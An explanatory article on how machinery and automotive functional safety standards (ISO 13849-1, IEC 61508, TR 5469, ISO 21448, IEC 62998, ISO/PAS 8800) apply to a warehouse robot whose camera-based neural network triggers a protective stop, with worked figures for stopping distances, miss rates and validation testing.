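ISO 13849-1 also has rules for parameters that users set through software, such as the size of a scanner's protective zone. Applying these rules to the network's parameters, which are also numbers in a file, would help to show that the file reached the robot uncorrupted, but not that the values are right, since engineers cannot check a network's parameters one by one.

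Neither machinery standard names AI in its scope, and readers disagree about what such an omission means. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* treats ISO 26262, the automotive standard, as permitting AI because the standard does not mention it. Analog Devices argues that a developer would in theory fall back on IEC 61508 where ISO 26262 gives no guidance. For machinery, the second view is safer, because a builder who uses a neural network still has to meet the general software requirements.

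ISO 10218:2025 does not give robot builders more help. Hartmann and colleagues list its main changes as cybersecurity, collaborative applications, robot classification and more detailed functional safety requirements, but not AI. The new edition aligns its functional safety requirements with the current ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, so the software rules in those two standards also apply to industrial robots.

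ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report, explains how to include machine-learned functions in the risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, provided that the functions act within specified limits. A builder could use it to consider what happens if a learned policy swings the robot's arm unexpectedly. But the report excludes safety systems that contain AI, such as safety-related sensors, so it does not cover a learned detector that triggers the stop. ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020), an American report, covers AI in machinery safety and aims to help safety engineers communicate with data scientists, who may know little about the machine's hazards.

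### The warehouse robot at PL d

If the risk assessment requires PL d and a certified laser scanner triggers the stop, the builder can connect the scanner to the motor contactors with function blocks in a limited variability language and complete the software work under ISO 13849-1. A learned policy may steer the robot, but it is not part of the safety function, so the AI row does not apply.

The builder may still want a camera and a neural network to trigger the stop, because a scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane near the floor can miss someone leaning out from a shelf. The detector's code is in C++, so the rules for embedded software apply. At PL d, ISO 13849-1 does not refer the developer to IEC 61508-3, so the builder could argue that the latter's AI row is irrelevant. That would make little difference, because the measures in ISO 13849-1 include coding standards and code review,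 which suit the program around the model but not its parameters. The standard's functional tests do apply to the model, but the builder still has to decide how many images of people are enough.

Under IEC 61508, the builder needs the assessor's agreement whichever way the AI row is read. If the row covers neural networks, the builder has to justify using one at SIL 2. Otherwise, the builder has to justify omitting each highly recommended technique that the model cannot satisfy. The second justification is longer but more useful, because each omission raises a specific question.

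For example, a coding standard is meant to make code easier to verify. The builder might instead offer rules for the training data on how to label a half-hidden person and who checks the labels. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, expects developers to close such gaps with alternative safety arguments and notes that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI. Data rules can reduce labelling mistakes, but the assessor may reasonably ask whether they make the finished network any easier to verify. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls the verification of learned subsystems in safety-critical applications an open question.

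The builder has more freedom with a less demanding function. Suppose the scanner still handles the stop, and the network only slows the robot when it detects someone further away. If the risk assessment assigns PL c to this slowing function, the corresponding level is SIL 1, where the AI row has no recommendation and the 1997 draft lowers static analysis from HR to R. But the builder cannot choose PL c for convenience. If the scanner can stop the robot in time only when the network has already slowed it, people depend on the network as much as on the scanner, and the slowing function also needs PL d.

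## How does ISO/IEC TR 5469 classify AI in safety functions?

TR 5469 classifies an AI element by usage level and technology class. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how directly the element can affect a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far known methods can establish that the element is safe. A builder can use the two together to determine whether existing standards are enough, whether the element needs additional methods, or whether nobody yet knows how to show that it is safe.

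ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 as a technical report, which contains information and guidance but no requirements. A certifier cannot certify a robot to it, and a builder may depart from it without giving reasons. The classification scheme is more tentative still, presented only as "an example of a classification scheme" in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces.

### Usage levels and technology classes

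An element belongs to class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards cover it only partly, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It belongs to class III if the standards don't cover it and no known methods can give it the properties it needs. The table combines the classes with the usage levels.

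| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | existing standards | existing standards plus extra methods | no known way | no |
| A2 | Runs in the safety system but cannot make such decisions | existing standards | existing standards plus extra methods | no known way | no |
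| B1 | Helps only to develop a function, which can then decide automatically | existing standards | existing standards plus extra methods | no known way | no |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decisions possible | existing standards | existing standards plus extra methods | no known way | no |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | existing standards | existing standards plus extra methods | no known way | no |
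| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | existing standards | existing standards | existing standards | yes |

The first five rows of the table permit exactly the same things. TR 5469 notes that the extra methods vary in effectiveness between usage levels, but the table does not show how much less evidence a level C element needs than a level A1 element. The table also doesn't mention SILs or performance levels, so a builder has to work out separately what PL d requires of a class II detector.

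Level D is the exception because the safety function does not depend on the AI there. Builders have long put uncertified parts in their machines and protected people from them by conventional means. They can do the same with a class III policy, provided that it cannot affect the safety function.

A class applies to one element, not to the whole robot. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. Learning from data does not rule out class I, though. Suppose developers fit a formula for the robot's stopping distance to a series of test stops:

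distance = t × v + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, and the fitted parameters are the reaction time t and the deceleration a. If the fit gives 0.2 seconds and 1.5 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 1.05 metres to stop. An engineer can compare both parameters with the data sheets for the controller and the brakes. TR 5469 allows class I for a model like this because people can analyse and verify its learned parameters after training. The parameters of a neural network are usually too complex to check this way.

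Only level D allows an element to keep learning while the robot works. Verification covers the behaviour that the developers tested, and continued learning changes that behaviour. Developers may still retrain the person detector offline and verify the new version before installing it. TR 5469 is not quite consistent on this point, because a later clause only advises developers to consider self-changing systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C. The table's stricter rule is the better guide for a robot that works near people.

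### Classifying five parts of the warehouse robot

The person detector runs inside the safety system, and its output decides whether the robot stops, so it is level A1. TR 5469 assigns the same level to two networks in its worked examples. One estimates distances for a warehouse robot's protective stop, and the other interprets camera images so that a car can brake for pedestrians. TR 5469 places both in class II, which gives the builder a non-binding precedent for the detector.

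**A network that diagnoses camera faults** looks for dirt on the lens, blur or a frozen picture. Diagnostics are the standard example of A2, but according to a note in TR 5469, the rating can change with the importance of the diagnosis. If the builder counts the network's checks towards the diagnostic coverage that the safety function needs, and the network classifies a dirty lens as clean, the detector keeps searching images in which people can't be seen. If the network also stops the robot whenever it finds dirt, it makes an automated decision, and an assessor could reasonably ask for A1. A2 is easier to defend if a conventional test of image sharpness provides most of the diagnostic coverage.

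**An AI tool that writes safety code** never runs on the robot, so it belongs to level B. Whether it is B1 or B2 depends on what "automated decision-making of the function" means. If the phrase refers to the finished function, the tool is B1, because the code it writes will decide when to stop the robot. If it refers to the tool's freedom to act without a human, the tool could be B2 when an engineer reviews every line it writes. The wording for B1 favours the first reading.

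The class is harder to determine. A large language model that writes code could well be class III, and the table lists no known way to use it at level B. But engineers can review and test the code as if a colleague had written it, and the safety argument then relies on the code rather than on the model. The table does not distinguish this case from one in which the code runs on the robot without review or testing.

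A learned route planner may send the robot through a busy aisle to save time, where it has to stop for people more often. TR 5469's example of level C is a change in the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act. A detector that misses one person in 20 million uses up half of the PL d limit at ten encounters an hour and reaches twice the limit at 40.

Level C assumes that reaching an acceptable risk does not depend on the AI working correctly. If the builder's risk assessment relies on the planner to keep the robot out of busy aisles, the planner is part of the protection, and level C is too lenient. The builder can avoid this by designing the safety function for the busiest route the planner could choose.

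A grasping policy moves a robot's arm, and a certified scanner stops the whole robot whatever the policy does. The policy is level D if there is "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", for instance through a hypervisor, a program that keeps other programs on the same computer apart. It can then be class III and can keep learning from the bins it drops. But a hypervisor separates only the software. If the arm can hold a bin in front of a safety camera, the policy affects the safety function physically and belongs at level C, where class III has no known justification. The builder would have to restrict the arm's movements or place the camera where the arm cannot block it.

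Builders have an incentive to choose level D because it accepts any class and allows continued learning. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns level D to a model that helps operators understand how leaked hydrogen spreads. It argues that an independent emergency shutdown, built with conventional safety logic, performs the safety function. That argument is sound for the shutdown, but TR 5469 gives "C or D" for systems that help a human supervisor foresee the results of a decision. If operators rely on the model's forecast to decide whether to enter a room, a wrong forecast can put them at risk before the shutdown acts, and an assessor might prefer level C.

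### From desired properties to acceptance criteria

Once a builder has placed the detector at A1 and provisionally in class II, the table promises "an appropriate set of requirements" but does not list them. TR 5469 offers a procedure for deriving them, called the three-stage realization principle. It divides an AI system into three stages:

1. Data acquisition, in which the system collects its inputs.
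2. Knowledge induction, in which developers turn data and human knowledge into a model. Training belongs here.
3. Processing and generation of outputs, in which the finished model does its job.

This is meant to make developers examine the data as well as the program, not to replace the safety life cycle. For each stage, they choose desirable properties, break each one down into topics, select methods to address those topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. They then need an overall argument, such as an assurance case, that connects the criteria to a general principle of acceptable risk. One such principle is ALARP, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", which compares a new system with existing ones. For the warehouse robot, GAMAB could mean showing that people are at least as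 safe as they are around robots that rely on laser scanners.

The builder might begin with robustness in the data acquisition stage. TR 5469 covers how well the network performs when hardware, surroundings or ageing disturb its input. For a warehouse camera, the topics include dust, vibration and failing lights. A suitable method is to record the same scenes with clean and dusty lenses, and the acceptance criterion could be the largest permissible drop in the detection rate.

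Specifiability, an important property in the knowledge induction stage, concerns how developers express what the network must learn. It covers the labelling policy, including how to treat half-hidden people. In the car example, two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10%. For 50,000 warehouse images, that would be 5,000. The builder could then limit how often the labellers may disagree about whether a person is present.

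TR 5469 also deals with whether the data cover the known hazards. An annex sorts methods into tiers for low, middle and high requirements, and the middle tier includes pairwise coverage. Suppose the developers distinguish five postures, four kinds of clothing, three light levels and three degrees of concealment. That makes 180 combinations, but 20 well-chosen ones include every pair of values, such as crouching with dark clothing, or dark clothing with dim light. The data may still lack a crouching worker in dark clothing who is half hidden in dim light. The high tier can require coverage of triples or particular combinations, but the annex does not specify which tier corresponds to PL d.

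In the processing stage, the builder has to make the detector verifiable by defining a correct output and a way to measure it. TR 5469 suggests measuring performance at the level of pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets. The distinction between images and sequences is important for a moving robot because two detectors that both find people in 99% of images can pose different risks. One might miss everyone for one frame in 100, which is probably harmless. The other might miss one person in 100 throughout the robot's approach, which is dangerous.

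A criterion for sequences limits how many frames in a row the detector may miss a person. At 1.5 metres per second and 20 frames per second, the robot travels 7.5 centimetres between frames. If the protective zone has 30 centimetres to spare, the limit is four frames. The developers also need to decide before testing how much test data to use and when to stop. Otherwise they could keep testing until they got a good result.

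### The revision of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". IEC's draft of part 4, which contains the standard's definitions, adds entries for them. The scope clauses in the drafts of parts 1 and 3 sort AI by class and do not mention the usage levels.

In the draft of part 1 that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms only "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440", a specification still in preparation. Class III appears only in a note, which allows the SIL concept for hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A computer could therefore have SIL 2-rated hardware while running a class III detector that the rating would not cover.

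The draft of part 3, on software, is worded differently. IEC lists class I as one item and classes II and III together as another, both under "does apply". The draft mentions TS 22440 only in a note, as a source of further details. Read literally, part 3 covers class III software that part 1 leaves out, and it does not make TS 22440 a condition for class II.

This may be an editing mistake, because it is odd to list the classes as two separate items and then treat them identically. The part 1 draft also has visible errors, including a sentence that breaks off in the middle of a word. Even on the literal reading, a builder could not claim a SIL for a class III detector under either draft, because the standard would impose requirements that class III elements by definition cannot meet. The difference between the drafts matters more for class II, because a builder who read only part 3 might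 treat TS 22440 as optional.

Neither draft explains how to certify a trained model. The foreword to part 3 limits its treatment of AI to references to outside guidance, so TS 22440 will have to supply the methods. A joint working group is writing it, and BSI, the British standards body, describes the group as a combination of AI experts and functional safety experts. The safety experts come from the IEC subcommittee that also maintains IEC 61508. The project began as a single document, but the committee divided it in May 2024:

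- TS 22440-1 contains requirements and is meant for use together with the applicable functional safety standards.
- TS 22440-2 contains guidance, with details on machine learning.
- TS 22440-3 contains examples of application.

All three parts cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, but unlike a technical report, it can contain requirements that an assessor can check.

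| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| TR 5469 | published in January 2024 |
| IEC 61508, edition 2 | current edition, published in 2010 |
| IEC 61508, edition 3, parts 1 and 3 | final votes closed on 13 November 2026; not yet published |
| IEC 61508, edition 3, part 4 | final draft registered on 1 June 2026; not yet published |
| TS 22440-1 and TS 22440-2 | in development; registered as projects in May 2024 |
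| TS 22440-3 | committee draft; comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |

In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association, whose members help write the standard, forecasts the third edition for early 2027. That forecast may be out of date, because the association still lists the 2025 voting draft as due in 2026. The published text may differ from the 2025 drafts. IEC's summary of the final part 1 still mentions the software technology classes among the main changes, but its summary of part 3 no longer mentions AI.

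If edition 3 comes out before TS 22440 and keeps the wording of the part 1 draft, it will depend on requirements that have not yet been published. The builder of a class II detector would then have to agree the extra methods with the assessor, much as today.

### Does the class depend on the assessor?

Two competent assessors could arguably place the same network on different sides of the boundary between classes II and III. An element is class II if suitable methods exist for the properties it needs, but developers select those properties case by case, and TR 5469 sets no threshold for how well a method must work. A developer who chooses undemanding properties will therefore reach class II more easily.

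Two assessors could both read the document correctly and still put the person detector in different classes. The annex on methods lists several techniques for robustness, including adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images, and calculating how much an image can change before the output might change. One assessor could conclude that methods exist and accept the detector as class II. But the same annex calls ensuring robustness "currently a difficult problem", so another could place the detector in class III.

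The worked examples do not resolve this. For the warehouse robot, TR 5469 analyses one property, verifiability, in the processing stage. It then states that the same analysis applies to the other properties and concludes that the network is class II. The analysis names types of evidence, such as test plans and predetermined stopping criteria, but gives no required detection rate. The example includes the question of how many training images are sufficient but does not answer it.

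The classification is also circular, because developers are supposed to use the class to determine which requirements apply, but they can be sure of class II only after finding methods that meet those requirements. A team could spend a year collecting data for a class II detector and then learn that the assessor considers it class III. A component's class can also change over time, because class III refers to what was known when ISO and IEC published the document. A new verification method could move an unchanged network from class III to class II.

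One defence of the scheme is that functional safety has always relied on judgement. Assessors already decide whether a person could step out of a robot's way and whether a developer's reasons for omitting a technique are good enough. An example in a guidance document does not need a sharp boundary, and a fixed list of acceptable networks would soon be obsolete. The criticism also applies less to the usage levels, because assessors can check many of them against the design, for instance by tracing whether the detector's output reaches the motor contactors.

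The criticism becomes more serious with the third edition of IEC 61508, because under the part 1 draft the class determines whether the standard covers the software at all. A disagreement between assessors could therefore decide whether a builder can seek a SIL. The requirements in TS 22440-1 could narrow the disagreement if they include measurable criteria, and the examples in TS 22440-3 could provide precedents. Until then, a builder can reduce the risk by agreeing on the properties, methods and thresholds with the assessor in writing before collecting the data.

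## What if perception works as designed and still misses a person?

A detector can miss a worker crouching behind a pallet even though its camera, computer and software all work as designed. Functional safety analysis mainly covers faults, so it can leave out this danger. Carmakers address it separately as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is inadequate even without a fault. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers SOTIF (ISO, 2022). Machine builders have another route, which specifies what a protective sensor must be able to detect.

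### Why fault analysis misses the crouching worker

Safety engineers commonly go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail. For the warehouse robot, their list might include a dirty lens, a frozen picture, a corrupted parameter and a motor contactor that sticks. Each entry gets a countermeasure, such as a test of image sharpness.

Suppose a worker crouches behind a pallet with only the head and one shoulder showing. The camera takes a sharp picture, and every parameter in memory is correct. The network gives the picture a "person" score of 0.31, but the robot stops only above 0.5, so it drives on. All the self-tests pass. A second, identical channel would also calculate 0.31, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. The PFH stays the same because it covers only hardware failures.

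An engineer could call this a systematic failure, since it comes from the design and every robot in the fleet would repeat it. ISO accepts that reading but keeps the two subjects apart because they need different countermeasures. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make the system deviate from it, whereas this robot worked as designed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers then have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. For a machine builder, the label matters less than where the search for hazards begins. Engineers may find the case of the crouching worker if they start from situations in the aisle, but not if they start from broken parts.

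### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in technical performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour. A labelling guide for the training images that mentions only standing and walking people is a weakness in the specification, and a camera that cannot show a person against a sunlit door is a weakness in technical performance.

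A triggering condition is a circumstance in which such a weakness leads to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The system's inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever made it misidentify that sign. Foreseeable misuse can also be a triggering condition, such as when a supervisor sends the warehouse robot into an unlit yard.

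This distinction gives the builder two ways to intervene, improving the camera or hanging a blind over the door to remove the glare. It also helps with redundant sensors. Suppose the robot has both a camera and a laser scanner, and a worker leans out from a shelf above the scanner's beam while low sun blinds the camera. Neither weakness alone would have caused a collision. ISO calls these multiple-point functional insufficiencies, and an engineer who examined each sensor separately could dismiss both.

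A function can need a SOTIF analysis even if it has no required integrity level. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, examined a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. Their fault-based analysis assigned no integrity level to unintended activation because the driver stays responsible. Their SOTIF analysis of the same function found that severe injuries could follow if the perception system wrongly judged a road to be suitable. They traced this to a possible flaw in what the network had learned, and added a requirement for a different kind of sensing to confirm the car's location. They assumed the remaining risk was too high rather than measuring it, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show how common such hazards are.

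### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| Area | Scenarios | Warehouse example | Work for the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | known, not hazardous | a worker crosses a well-lit aisle and the robot stops | confirm by testing |
| 2 | known, hazardous | the detector misses a worker crouching behind a pallet | change the design or restrict its use, then test again |
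| 3 | unknown, hazardous | reflections from new shelving hide people, and nobody has noticed | search through varied tests, simulation and monitoring |
| 4 | unknown, not hazardous | an untested situation that the robot would handle | none directly |

Developers first specify the function, identify its hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, modify the design and plan the tests. According to Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, verification concentrates on area 2 and validation on area 3. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that developers must use the results to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is also acceptable, and must keep monitoring the system in the field.

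Finding a new hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, which alone makes nobody safer. Only a successful countermeasure moves the scenario to area 1. A restriction on use, by contrast, removes even scenarios that nobody has discovered. For example, if the builder bars the robot from the loading dock, every hazardous scenario there disappears.

### Working through the warehouse robot

Suppose the builder wants the camera and its network to trigger the stop, and the risk assessment requires PL d. The hazardous behaviour is that the robot keeps driving towards a person. A first list of triggering conditions might look like this:

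| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Measure | Validation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun through the dock door | performance: the bright door washes out the image | blinds, and a lower speed near the door | people cross there on clear mornings in each season |
| Shrink-wrap that reflects lamps or blurs a person behind it | performance: the network takes the person for background | no wrapped pallets near crossings; more training images with film | people stand behind and beside several kinds of film |
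| A pallet that hides most of a person | performance: too little of the body is visible | a lower speed at blind spots | people emerge at measured distances |
| A crouching, kneeling or lying worker | specification: the labelling guide covers only upright people | a new guide, new images and retraining | people of different builds take up each posture |
| High-visibility clothing absent from the training data | specification: the data requirements omit it | images of the site's own vests, and retraining | the same people walk past with and without vests |

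The last condition is easy to overlook because a vest that helps a forklift driver notice a worker may also make the worker look unlike the people in the network's training data. Three of the measures involve retraining, after which the developers have to repeat the tests for all five conditions.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies ISO 21448 to a car's trajectory planner, reproduces the standard's suggested methods for listing triggering conditions. They include studying the requirements, boundary values, system architecture, field experience and common triggering conditions. Low sun could be a common triggering condition for the robot if it disturbs the camera and the scanner together. These methods do not ensure a complete list. Wan (2025) states in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis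 with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature methodology exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically, so two teams could produce different lists for the same robot.

A measure such as a lower speed has to be set as a specific value. Suppose a pallet hides a worker until the robot is 0.6 metres away. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so it would hit the worker even with a perfect detector. From 0.8 metres per second, it needs 0.37 metres. That leaves 0.23 metres, so at 20 frames per second the detector could miss the worker in five successive frames and the robot would still stop in time.

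Next, the builder sets an acceptance criterion, which expresses how much risk is tolerable. Assume that the network may miss people at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the half share of the PL d limit used earlier. The builder reserves half of this for situations that are not on the list and divides the rest equally, so each condition gets 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the robot meets a crouching worker in its path once in 100 hours, the permissible miss rate is

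5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour ÷ 0.01 encounters per hour = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter

or one in 200,000. If everyone on the site wears the unfamiliar vests, the robot meets them ten times an hour, and the limit is one in 200 million.

ISO distinguishes the acceptance criterion from the validation target, a value developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. The target might be a number of staged approaches without a miss. At 100 approaches a day, 200,000 would take more than five years, and the team would still have to work out statistically how much confidence they give. The builder can reduce the testing needed by changing the site. If marked pallet bays keep crouching workers out of the robot's path except once in 10,000 hours, the limit rises to one miss in 2,000 encounters, which a team can test. But the safety argument then depends on people using the bays, so someone has to check that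 they do.

The builder chose this division of the risk, and an assessor could reject it. PL d was never meant to limit a detector's mistakes, and the equal split is only a convenience. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that, for higher levels of automation, ISO 21448 suggests deriving component performance from a risk limit for the whole vehicle but is vague about how to do it.

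Finally, the team turns each condition into tests. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a test scenario as a triggering condition combined with an operational situation, with pass-fail criteria based on how the vehicle responds. To test glare, the team might have the robot leave the dock at full permitted speed while someone crosses from the left. The robot passes if it stops before contact. Mannequins would be safer than volunteers, but a network may respond differently to a mannequin than to a person. The team could instead record real people while a human drives the robot slowly, then replay the images to the detector.

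### How researchers have applied SOTIF to mobile robots

Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, automated the search for triggering conditions. They tested a simulated robot that had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. It senses its surroundings with seven lidar beams, none of which faces backwards. One language model proposes arrangements of up to ten extra obstacles and 20 tiles, and a second criticises them. The robot then attempts each arrangement. If it crashes more than 24 times, visits fewer than 75% of the tiles or has a low success score, the program generates similar arrangements. Otherwise, the program tries different ones.

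The researchers report that this search found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods. It ran on a single laptop, so a small robot maker could afford it. However, the simulated room contains only stationary obstacles and no people. A search like this can find a row of pallets that traps the robot, but it can find hazards caused by glare or shrink-wrap only if the simulator reproduces their effect on the sensor.

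In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) defined a use case for identifying triggering conditions and applied it to the collision avoidance function of a physical mobile test platform they had built. Their aim was to validate driving functions for cars, so the platform stands in for a road vehicle. Neither study gives a warehouse builder a tested list of conditions under which a camera misses people, or a miss rate for any of them.

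### Specifying what a sensor must detect

Machine builders already have standards for sensors that protect people. IEC 61496 covers electro-sensitive protective equipment, such as light curtains and laser scanners. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), a draft titled *Safety of machinery* in English, describes that standard's guidance as clear but limited. IEC 61496 addresses specific sensor technologies in typical indoor industrial conditions. Its test objects represent parts of an adult's body through their shape and reflectivity.

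A test object works well for a laser scanner because engineers understand the physics. If the scanner detects a dark cylinder the size of a leg at three metres, it should also detect a lighter or thicker leg at that distance, since more light returns. A single difficult object can therefore stand for many easier ones. The same reasoning fails for a neural network, which may detect a cylinder and miss a person, or the reverse. There is also no single person who is always the hardest to detect, since a tall worker in dark clothing may be hard to detect in one aisle and easy in the next.

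IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, extends beyond IEC 61496 to cover newer technologies such as radar, combinations of sensors, and functions such as classifying objects. The 2026 draft would make it a full international standard. Voting closed on 1 May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027. The specification's central concept is detection capability, the ability to detect within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies. The manufacturer has to describe the objects, their physical properties and the environmental influences, whatever technology the sensor uses. The draft mentions that sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks, and an annex gives children's body sizes.

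This approach suits the crouching worker better than a PFH calculation does. The draft sets limits on the loss of detection capability from environmental interference, even when no part has failed. It links the sensor's performance class to PL and SIL, so a builder can compare that class with the level the risk assessment requires. It also provides for the sensor to send confidence information with its decision or measurement.

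The specification's third part, IEC (2023), covers sensor technologies and algorithms. It includes clauses on using algorithms to detect objects, make detection more dependable and provide confidence information. It also gives guidance on choosing representative physical properties and on analysing interference from surrounding objects, which would cover shrink-wrap. A builder still has to decide which properties are representative for a network whose decisions may depend on clothing patterns or background.

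A manufacturer could exclude direct sunlight from the camera's "limits of use", and missing someone in glare would then not count as a loss of detection capability. The exclusion is legitimate if the builder keeps direct sunlight away from the camera. Otherwise, the robot can hit someone even though the sensor meets its specification.

The builder can use triggering-condition analysis to discover that crouching and glare matter, then use IEC 62998 to write them into the sensor's specification, with crouching people as an object class and glare as an environmental influence. A machinery assessor is also more likely to know a sensor standard than an automotive one.

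### Does a road-vehicle method work in a warehouse?

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so a robot builder cannot claim conformity with it but can still use its concepts in an assurance case. The standard explicitly covers insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, and Abbaspour and colleagues combine it with ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive document on AI safety. ISO 21448 excludes functions with well-established safety measures, such as airbags. By the same logic, a robot builder could apply its method to the camera and leave a certified laser scanner to its own product standard.

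In the automotive analysis, controllability often means that a driver can correct the car's mistake. That assumption has to change for a warehouse robot, which has no driver, so the person in its path has to step aside. ISO 13849 already accounts for whether people can avoid the hazard, and a worker crouching with their back to the robot probably cannot.

Carmakers can derive an acceptable risk from the number of accidents per kilometre, and the bibliography of ISO 21448 lists several accident databases. A warehouse operator may have only a few injury reports and no record of how many hours people and robots spent in the same aisles. The operator could instead set a risk limit for the robot using any of four principles listed by Abbaspour and colleagues. Two of these are ALARP and GAMAB. The third, positive risk balance, requires the robot's safety benefits to outweigh the new risks. The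 fourth, minimal endogenous mortality (MEM), compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

GAMAB compares the robot with an existing system, so the choice of system can decide the result. A camera-guided robot might be safer than a forklift with a hurried driver but more dangerous than a robot with a certified scanner. The robot with the scanner is the fairer comparison because the builder could have fitted one. Whichever principle the builder chooses, the safety function must still meet the performance level set by the risk assessment.

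A warehouse is easier to test for than a public road because its operator controls much of the environment. Suppose it has 12 blind corners, three lighting conditions, four kinds of load and five relevant postures. Testers could stage all 720 combinations, but they could not do the same for every junction a car may meet. The operator can also keep visitors out, fix the speed in each aisle and decide what workers wear. But the layout does not limit what people do, and pallets move every day. A manufacturer that sells the robot to 50 warehouses has to repeat part of the analysis at each one, or state limits of use that every buyer can follow.

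BSI describes validation under ISO 21448 as covering enough of the operating environment to discover unknown triggering conditions. Developers can't count the conditions that remain undiscovered, but they can measure how often new ones turn up. During a trial, a certified scanner could handle stopping the robot while the camera's detector runs without controlling anything. Whenever the scanner detected a person whom the camera missed throughout the approach, the robot would save the images and an engineer would identify the cause.

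Suppose the trial lasts 20,000 robot-hours and records 400 misses, eight of which have causes that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of misses with one-off causes as the chance that the next miss will have a new cause, which here is 8 ÷ 400, or 2%. At 0.02 misses per hour overall, misses from undiscovered causes should occur about 4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is 1,600 times the 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ that the builder reserved for situations outside the list, and correcting all the known causes would not reduce this rate.

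To bring the estimate down to the limit, the developers would need to find no more than one such cause in four million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock could collect those hours in less than six months, as long as the scanners protect people in the meantime. The estimate assumes that the sites, the work and the network stay the same. It also leaves out people both sensors miss, such as someone leaning out above the scanner's beam, so the builder would need another way to find those cases.

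## What can robotics take from ISO/PAS 8800 and other automotive work?

Robot builders can borrow most of the method in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), but they can't claim conformity with it because it covers series-production road vehicles. It guides developers from setting a safety requirement through training a network to monitoring it in use. ISO 21448 helps them discover, for example, that a detector misses crouching workers, but it offers little specific guidance on training data.

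### How three standards divide the work

ISO 26262 deals with faults. Developers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), which is how hard it would be for someone to prevent the harm. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a sum of 7 across the three ratings gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

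ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is faulty, and PAS 8800 adapts both that standard and ISO 26262 to AI. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain which standard applies to which part of a system. The trained model comes under PAS 8800. Conventional code, such as code that resizes camera images, stays under ISO 26262 even if it sits inside the AI system. ISO 21448 also applies to systems with complex sensors such as cameras.

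PAS 8800 does not specify how good a network must be. A passage quoted by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, states that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would make the remaining risk acceptable. Each project therefore needs its own assurance argument, and most of the life cycle exists to supply evidence for it.

### The AI safety life cycle

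*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the life cycle to a network that detects stop signs. The vehicle's safety team first decides how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, then uses that figure to set the maximum probability of missing any one sign. The team then considers the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs, and the braking distance. The network must therefore detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

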